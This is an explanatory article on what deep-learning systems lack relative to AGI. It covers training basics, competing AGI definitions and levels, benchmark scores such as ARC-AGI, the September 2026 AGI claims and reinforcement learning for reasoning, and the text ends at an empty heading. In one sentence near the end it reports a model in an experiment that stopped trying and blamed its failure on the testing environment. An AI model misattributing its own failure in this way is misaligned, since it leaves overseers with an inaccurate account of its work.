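# From deep learning to artificial general intelligence: the missing capabilities and the proposals for adding them

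## Narrow systems, general systems and the steps proposed between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive abilities. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, such as playing chess or sorting photographs. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, first produced powerful narrow systems. It then produced language models, which write, translate, program and do mathematics, but still fail at things most adults can do. Researchers disagree about which abilities these models lack, how to add them, and whether some of the models already count as AGI.

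### How a language model works

A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. A layer multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The next layer does much the same with the output. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

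Suppose a network has the job of continuing a piece of text, and the text so far is "The last train to Leeds leaves at". The network's output is a probability for every word it might put next. In the document that supplied the sentence, the next word is "eleven", and the network gave "eleven" a probability of 0.02. Training turns this into a penalty, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability: −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. A probability of 0.5 would have cost only 0.7. Gradient descent then calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

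w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss, and η is a small number that sets the size of each step. A single step changes the weights very little, but over trillions of words the steps turn random weights into a system that predicts text well. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining.

Nearly all language models use one network design, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its central operation, attention, lets the model draw on the other words in the text as it processes each one, and how much each word counts depends on the text. When the model processes the word "at", it can draw on "last", "train" and "Leeds", and also on a timetable that the user pasted in several pages earlier. The context window is the amount of text and other input the model can attend to at once. If the timetable is inside the window, the model can use it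 to answer. This is an example of in-context learning, which means adapting to new information without any change to the weights. The weights normally stay fixed once a model is in use, so the timetable is not carried over to a new session.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts. For example, a developer asks the model when a 22:47 train will arrive if the journey takes two and a quarter hours, lets it try many times, and adjusts its weights to make attempts that end in the correct answer, 01:02, more likely. The developer needs a way to check the answer but doesn't need a worked solution for the model to copy.

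To buy the ticket, a model needs software that passes it the request, runs the searches it calls for, puts the results into its context window, keeps notes and submits the payment. This software is the harness, and a model that pursues a goal through it over many steps is an agent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, recommends testing the whole system, including its tools, because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may not be separable. The paper acknowledges that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, rather as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. When an agent fails to buy the ticket, the fault may therefore lie in the model's weights or in the harness, and the remedy depends on which is at fault.

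### From one task to many

Early narrow systems ran largely on rules and knowledge that people wrote down. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment, and IBM's Deep Blue played chess. Neural networks later handled problems that hand-written rules had not solved, with AlexNet classifying images and AlphaGo playing Go. These systems were still narrow, and more training at Go would not have taught AlphaGo to read a train timetable. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish narrow from general systems by who chooses the task. Engineers choose a narrow system's task in advance, and much of their hardest work is collecting and labelling data for it. A network trained on several tasks is still narrow, since it is limited to the tasks its engineers had in mind.

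Language models also train on a single task, predicting the next word, but doing it well involves many others. To complete a sentence about when the last train leaves, it helps to know grammar, that trains keep timetables, and that last trains tend to run late in the evening. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026) that Agüera y Arcas has called language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to a much broader capacity. In-context learning then lets the user choose the task. One of the essay's examples is a request for "equiantonyms", which the prompt defines as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. An engineer is unlikely to have prepared a dataset for this task.

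Musser points out that brain damage can take away a person's language but leave their ability to do mathematics and play chess intact. The idea that language brings other abilities with it is therefore a hypothesis about language models in particular, and the evidence from them is mixed.

Users notice the mixture as unevenness, or "jaggedness". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the typical experience as getting a crisp, correct answer to one prompt, then a plausible, confident and wrong answer to a similar-looking one. The paper cites a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. An average score is little help to users who cannot tell which kind of task they have.

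Training probably explains part of this. The internet holds vast amounts of finished prose and code, but far fewer records of someone managing a construction project through three weeks of delays. Reinforcement learning is also easiest where a program can check the answer. The form of the input also matters. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that top models that year scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. Low scores on the image version therefore reflected poor visual perception more than poor reasoning.

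*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) presumes that the failures stem from a few missing abilities, among them metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and cognitive flexibility. A competent adult can compensate for a weakness, as a procrastinating student does by working harder after a bad mark, but a model without metacognition would not detect the weakness. If the failures do share a cause, fixing them would require a new ability. But each failure could instead have its own cause and its own fix, in which case the remedy would mostly be more of the same training.

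The unevenness has persisted through several generations of models, though it has changed in character. Ethan Mollick, a writer on the use of AI, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and concluded in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the unevenness was no longer a matter of simple errors or hallucinations, which made it harder to describe. It shows up most clearly in ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI tested models on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked them by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these newer models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard for an employee when they took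 the test in November, though both topped Epoch's index of general capability. Part of the gap between benchmark scores and performance at work comes from the benchmarks, which favour tasks that are easy to grade and which developers sometimes train for directly.

### What AGI has meant

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again independently in 2001, for a book by Ben Goertzel, as Burnell and colleagues recount. Both men used "general" to mean broad. Since then, Musser notes, many people have come to use the term for something superhuman, which confuses breadth with level of ability. A system can have one without the other, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow,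 and the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

*Position*, the Google DeepMind paper usually known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), explicitly separates generality from performance. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches some standard, and performance is how high that standard is compared with people. The paper uses these as the two axes of a grid and places real systems in it as of September 2023.

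| Level of performance | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
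| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the skill, so a model's English prose is measured against that of fluent, literate adults. A general system is rated by the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, so a few excellent results don't raise its level. It doesn't need physical skills, but it must be able to do metacognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

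The grid measures generality crudely, with only two columns, narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed five degrees of generality instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), their scale depends on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. This scale is a better fit because there are many possible degrees of generality between a chess engine and a person.

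Whether ChatGPT counted as AGI in 2023 depended on the definition. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that it and its rivals were already AGI, comparing them to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but still the first true general-purpose electronic computer. Morris and colleagues put the same models at the lowest level of general systems, judging them competent at short essays and simple programs but not at mathematics or getting facts right. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Morris and colleagues matched that threshold to their fourth level, three above where they placed ChatGPT.

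The three verdicts differ over how far breadth can make up for unreliability, not over what ChatGPT could do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that people have flaws too, and that a machine without any would be a superintelligence, which is a different project. Morris and colleagues answer that a model which writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet general in a way that matters. Both positions are coherent, but the second is more useful for finding out what is missing, because it directs attention to the tasks where a system falls short.

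Some researchers would add a condition about *how* a system gets its results. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet; it would have read far less than a person does and would learn better. Morris and colleagues exclude such conditions and count only what a system can do. But the amount of data a system needs also affects what it can do, because a system that needs enormous amounts to learn a skill will struggle with a job where little data exists.

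Newer models have not settled whether AGI has been reached. In early 2026, Todd compared four prominent definitions in *Do we already have AGI?* and answered "not yet" on each. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). In November, Mollick judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there, using a definition that requires the level of most human experts but covers only intellectual work at a computer. This definition leaves out dealing with other people and with the physical world, which make up a good part of most jobs.

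### Three sizes of advance

Khoja and Hiscott sort advances in AI into three sizes to try to say what it would take to close the gaps in ability exposed by the scores in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). Khoja also helped develop that paper's scored definition of AGI.

The smallest advance is business-as-usual research and engineering, which applies known methods, adds data and makes steady refinements. The evidence for what it can do includes scores on part of SPACE, a benchmark of spatial reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 scored 43.8% and its GPT-5 of August 2025 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. A standard breakthrough is larger, about the size of the step that produced OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. A paradigm shift reshapes the field, as the combination of pretraining and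 the transformer did by making it practical to build one model for many tasks.

The scheme is useful, but the boundaries between its categories are not sharp. GPT-5 is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not, so some of the gain on SPACE may be due to the breakthrough of 2024 rather than to routine work. Breakthroughs also become routine once everybody knows how to repeat them. The size of an advance is much easier to judge afterwards, so assigning a size to an ability that nobody has yet built is a forecast rather than a classification. Khoja and Hiscott forecast that business as usual would probably close every gap on their list except continual learning, the ability to go on learning from experience after training ends. They thought continual learning would need a breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift.

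The proposed additions change different parts of a system. Trained reasoning and new architectures change how a model arrives at an answer. External memory keeps information outside the weights between sessions, while continual learning would write it into them. A world model predicts the results of an action, planning uses such predictions to choose an action, and learning from experience uses the outcome for further training. An agent that books train journeys could use all of them. It would work out the connections, remember that the passenger hates early starts, predict that the passenger would miss a four-minute connection at York, choose another route, and use the outcome of this trip to improve the next booking.

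## How researchers identify and measure what is missing

Researchers need a list of what a system should be able to do before they can identify what it lacks. People are the only agreed example of general intelligence, so most lists start from psychology. For more than a century, psychologists have given people batteries of tests and looked at which scores correlate. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test will probably do well on another and, somewhat less reliably, on a test of mentally rotating shapes. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory uses these patterns to arrange abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

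### Ten abilities and one score

In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from this theory and defined AGI as AI that at least matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Each ability is worth ten points, earned on narrower tasks, and a system with all 100 counts as AGI. To test long-term memory storage, an examiner might ask about the plot of a film from last weekend, or for a balance sheet in a format that came up earlier in the week. The paper specifies the tasks, but examiners choose the best tests available and grade the answers. This makes the score harder to inflate by training on a fixed set of questions, but two careful examiners could arrive at different totals.

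OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 scored 27% and its GPT-5 of 2025 scored 57%.

| Ability (10 points each) | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to composing clear prose | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, working out what others know | 0 | 7 |
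| Working memory | Holding and changing information in active attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
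| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Ten of the thirty points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it could not handle images or sound. Most of the rest came from mathematics and reasoning. Retrieval scores did not improve. Both models produced ideas quickly but got no marks for avoiding hallucinations. The score for memory storage stayed at zero.

GPT-5's overall score of 57% is an average that includes a zero for memory storage. The paper compares a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power, and warns that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. If the overall score were the lowest ability score instead of the average, GPT-5 would fall to 0%, level with GPT-4, and the measure would show no progress over the two years between them. The choice of measure also affects which improvements count.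 Perfect memory storage would raise GPT-5's average to 67% and its minimum to 30%, its score for speed. Perfect vision would raise the average to 63% but leave the minimum at zero.

As a definition of AGI, though, the weakest-ability rule is too strict. A blind adult would score zero for visual processing, and therefore zero overall, despite clearly having general intelligence. People work around missing abilities, and developers do the same for models. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", such as filling an enormous context window with material that the model cannot store. How much a gap matters depends on how well the workaround performs, which neither the average nor the minimum score measures. The paper sensibly recommends reporting the score for each ability along with the total.

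The 57% figure is also old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5, so the score is weak evidence of how far the best current systems are from AGI on this definition.

### Human baselines, and a list based on judgement

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework that also has ten parts but divides the mind differently. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Attention and metacognition have their own categories, but mathematics and reading do not. Speed is not one of the ten because it depends partly on hardware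 and network connections. Dropping speed from the earlier list would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 60% (54 points out of 90). This small increase would come entirely from a decision about what counts as an ability.

Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol with three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions that were not in its training data, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results.
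2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same access to tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education.
3. Evaluators work out what share of these people the system beats on each faculty, which gives a profile of strengths and weaknesses.

The human sample gives the scores a clearer meaning. A system at the 30th percentile for memory remembers less well than most adults who finished school, whereas a score of 40% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't show how the system ranks against people. That older scale also sets a higher standard. A full score requires high proficiency in every area, but a system could beat the median adult on all ten of DeepMind's faculties without being outstanding at any.

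So far the protocol is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier frameworks for lacking robust comparisons with people, but the profiles in their own paper describe hypothetical systems. Good tests for much of the taxonomy did not exist when the paper came out. Along with it, they announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five abilities where they saw the largest gap in evaluation: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Researchers often say that language models lack several of these abilities. Because good tests are scarce, those claims rest on thinner evidence than claims about mathematics, which has many tests.

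Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, bases his shorter list on judgement instead of a test battery. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a forum post, compiles the list from two appearances. In an interview, he named reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning, which means breaking an action into successively smaller ones. In a later podcast, from around the time of GPT-5.2, he named continual learning and world models. He also still pointed to lapses in reasoning, as chatbots could solve some advanced mathematics problems and then make elementary mistakes.

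Hassabis would also require AGI to invent scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. His examples are inventing the game of Go, rather than playing it at a champion's level, and arriving at relativity from the information Einstein had. Nothing on Hendrycks and colleagues' list comes close to this, since few well-educated adults could do it. Hassabis's standard is therefore higher than theirs in this respect, though the two lists overlap.

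*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026), a literature survey, identifies five gaps: keeping a persistent internal state, pursuing goals autonomously, self-monitoring, interacting with an environment, and learning and adaptation. Like the other lists, it includes some form of lasting memory or learning after training. This agreement is some evidence that the capability is missing, but much weaker evidence than several independent findings would be, because the people making these lists study the same models and read each other's papers.

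### Whether human psychology is the right template

The psychological approach has a serious objection to answer. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but if the number is zero, nobody concludes that the robot is dead. (One of them, Olawale Salaudeen, is also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*.)

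The argument has a precise form. Psychologists assume that a person's score on a test item reflects a hidden trait:

X_i = α_i + λ_i · ξ + ε_i

Here X_i is the score on item i, ξ is the trait, α_i is the item's baseline score, λ_i is how strongly the item reflects the trait, and ε_i is noise. Test designers estimate these numbers from the answers of a large group of people. The test measures the same thing in a new group only if members with the same level of the trait get the same distribution of scores as everybody else:

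F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of scores and g is the group. This property is called measurement invariance. Memory for digits shows how it can fail. A person who can repeat nine digits backwards probably also copes well with complicated instructions, because both draw on working memory. A program that saves the digits in a file can repeat nine million of them, and its success is no guide at all to how it handles instructions.

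Two other papers raise the same doubt about the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory itself. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) asks whether applying it to language models is a category error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that applying the theory to models always distorts it, and recommends deriving an account of models' abilities from their own scores.

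Existing studies of this bottom-up kind have mixed results. Among people, one statistical factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores across a set of cognitive tests, so a single number summarises a person's performance moderately well. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger common factor among language models, which accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Some of this strength is probably an artefact, because later models are better at nearly everything and all of them train on much the same text. The factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024. Among models from after September 2024, when reasoning models appeared, it accounted for only 64%, but that group contained just four models.

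The five benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. None tests long-term memory, vision or hearing, so even if the common factor is real, it may leave out the abilities where GPT-5 looks least human. Language models in 2025 normally combined full marks in mathematics with an inability to form new memories, which in a person would be severe amnesia.

Burnell and colleagues answer part of the objection. Like Morris and colleagues, they count only what a system can do, and they accept that some human faculties may not matter for machines and that machines may have others that people lack. A simpler reply is that most definitions of AGI involve matching people, so human abilities are the natural yardstick even if they are a poor guide to a model's inner workings.

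This reply works for some uses of the scores but not for others. A system that cannot recall last weekend's film lacks an ability that people have, and showing this requires no theory of human memory. Generalising from a small test is much riskier. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, which the paper illustrates with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where a person must work out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". When a patient fails this test, a psychologist can use decades of results from other patients to predict difficulties elsewhere, but no comparable record exists for language models. Their failures on individual tasks are good evidence of gaps in those tasks, but a total such as 57% depends on a structure that nobody has yet shown in machines.

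### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In 2019, according to Krakauer's summary, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than as a list of abilities. If one player masters an unfamiliar game in ten rounds and another needs ten thousand, they may end up equally skilled, but the first learned far more from each round.

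ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize runs tests based on this idea and tries to use problems that are new to the system and need little background knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a rule and has to apply the rule to another grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, discover how the game works, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it.

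Both tests went very quickly from nearly impossible to nearly solved. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 (Chollet and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025), and GPT-5.5 had reached 85.0% by April 2026 (Doroshenko, *AI Benchmark Digest*, 2026). Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. At its launch every leading model scored under 1%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro highest at 0.37% (eWeek, *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*). GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

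The scoring rule makes this last climb look steeper than it was. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a system takes, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*, and squares the ratio:

score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 100%

A system that needs 100 actions where people need ten scores 1%, so a model could in principle finish every game and still score 1%. The early models, however, were failing to finish games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 attempts and found that models abandoned correct hypotheses and kept wrong ones. They often understood an action's local effect but misunderstood the game as a whole. ARC Prize later observed that once a leading model works out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The scoring rule may exaggerate Astra's improvement, but Astra could work out games that earlier models could not.

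Astra also took fewer actions than people, a measure on which ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead. The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public and was the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra took fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

Whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person depends on which resource we measure. ARC Prize paid its participants about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, while a full run of Astra cost more than $17,000, although such prices fall quickly. A more basic problem is that counting actions from the start of the game leaves out the vast amount of text used in pretraining, which is what critics such as Bach object to. A fair count would also have to include people's lifetime of experience, and nobody has a good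 way to produce such a count.

ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is true of very few jobs. In November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The gap first measured with these tests has largely closed, and ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended invention and AI that improves itself.

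### The announcements of September 2026

At Astra's launch, Greg Brockman said, "Welcome to the AGI era." *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that this was a claim about how people would later see the period, not a formal declaration that Astra had passed some measure of AGI. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said more bluntly, "AGI has arrived." Within hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

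Marcus was right about the definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists what an audit of an institution's AGI claim would need: a named organisation, a concrete definition, someone to certify the result, a rule for revising the definition, and documentary evidence. Neither statement came with a definition or a certifier. OpenAI's charter does define AGI, but Bauschard judged that the public evidence did not show Astra meeting that definition.

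Forrester, a consultancy, had written a definition of artificial general intelligence in August 2025. It requires software to pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools, and it has four stages. Forrester concluded that Astra had reached the first, although it also said that Astra's learning "dies with the run" and that its collaboration is weak. The first stage requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision. It was useful to forecast such systems, but the word "general" loses most of its meaning if they qualify.

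AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that no test for AGI is generally accepted, then compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed. These include Turing's imitation game and the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. They also include ten tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the ten look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

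The comparison showed strong results but large gaps in the evidence. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot account for.

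Treating one model's results as evidence of another's abilities can mislead. In the same month, for example, OpenAI presented a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society notes that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. Even a correct proof would not settle whether Hassabis's test of invention had been met, because mathematicians had posed the problem long before.

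## Training models to reason before they answer

Researchers often describe the step from the first chatbots to reasoning models using two terms that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. System 1 is fast, automatic thinking, and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) illustrates the difference with driving. On a familiar road home, a driver uses System 1 and can chat to a passenger. When the road is blocked, the driver asks the passenger to be quiet and uses System 2 to work out another route.

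Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in 2019 that the field had built only the fast kind of thinking. The slides for his lecture, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, labelled system 1 "Current DL" and system 2 "Future DL". Bengio listed reasoning, planning and a grasp of cause and effect among the abilities still to come. He also wanted systems that could combine familiar ideas in new ways, as a person does when breaking a car window with a headrest to escape. Goyal and Bengio thought that more data and computing power would be important, but that networks would also need new inductive biases, which are built-in assumptions that steer what a network learns.

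A form of system 2 then arrived with almost no change to the network. A transformer does the same fixed number of layers of calculation for each token, the word or piece of a word that it handles at one time. If it has to give the product of 37 and 46 immediately, all the work must fit into that one pass. If it first writes that 37 × 40 is 1,480 and 37 × 6 is 222, both results enter its context window, and the last step is an easy addition to 1,702. This is chain-of-thought reasoning. In 2022 researchers found that they could prompt it with a few worked examples, or simply with "Let's think step by step". (Some newer designs do the extra work in latent states, lists of numbers that the model never turns into words.)

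Written reasoning is slow, verbal and sequential, like system 2. It also depends on something like system 1, since the model produces each token in the chain with one quick prediction. Goyal and Bengio described human planning similarly, as relying on fast, unconscious processing to supply candidate solutions. But a chain of thought doesn't supply some of the capabilities on Bengio's list, such as learning from few examples.

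### Rewarding correct answers

A prompt can only bring out habits of reasoning that a model already has. Developers can train better habits by having people write out example solutions, but this is expensive and ties the model to human methods. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids both problems by automatically checking the model's own attempts against a known answer or, for a computer program, a set of tests.

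The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of the method in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a pretrained model and used a procedure called group relative policy optimisation. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of separate attempts at the same question.
2. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward, *r*.
3. The procedure compares each reward with the rest of the group to get that attempt's advantage, *A*.
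4. Gradient descent makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage of attempt *i* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

In the earlier example about when the 22:47 train arrives, suppose the model makes eight attempts and two end in the correct answer, 01:02. The correct attempts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. The update then makes the tokens in the two correct attempts more likely and those in the six wrong ones less likely.

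If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. It also learns nothing if all eight succeed, because every reward again equals the mean. A single success among eight has an advantage of +2.65, so the method most strongly reinforces correct answers that the model rarely finds. Training therefore needs difficult questions that the model can sometimes answer correctly.

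An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. DeepSeek's procedure instead uses the mean reward of a group of attempts at the same problem, which needs much less computation. It also limits how far one update can shift the probability of an attempt, and penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself.

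DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, its first model of this kind, without giving it worked solutions to copy. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the format separated the reasoning from the answer. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

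The responses also grew longer during training, although the reward did not depend on length. R1-Zero increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, and at one stage began using the word "wait" much more often. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance.

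### Spending more computation on each answer

A reasoning model can use more test-time compute, meaning computation done while answering, by writing a longer chain of thought, and this often helps. *HalluWorld* (2026), a test of whether models make things up, includes questions about long records from a computer terminal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 79.2% of them correctly without reasoning and 86.2% at its maximum reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 was less consistent on questions where the correct response was that the record did not contain the answer. It did best at its "high" setting, with 84.3%, but did worse at low, medium and extra-high than with no reasoning.

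How much a model reasons is a poor guide to how good it is. *TuringSpace* (2026) compared ten models on interactive spatial puzzles like those websites use to block bots. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, used 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and succeeded 32.0% of the time. Stronger models also concentrated their thinking on the harder puzzles, while weaker ones thought almost as long about the easy ones. *TuringSpace* attributes the strong models' success to thinking where it is needed. That is plausible, but a comparison of ten models cannot rule out that the strong models see the puzzles better and so have less to work out.

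Another way to spend computation is to make many attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem only 2% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but this is useful only if the correct attempt can be identified. One method is to choose the most common answer, which raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. This would fail on the 2% problem if the wrong attempts mostly agreed with each other. A reliable checker can pick out a single success among hundreds of failures, which is a great advantage in programming and formal mathematics.

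Checkers also help a model improve on its earlier attempts. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), researchers removed a well-known algorithm from a model and had it try to rediscover the algorithm over several rounds. Without feedback from a checker, the attempts became shorter and more generic, and in extreme cases the model stopped trying or attributed its failure to the testing environment.

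### Mathematics and physics by late 2026

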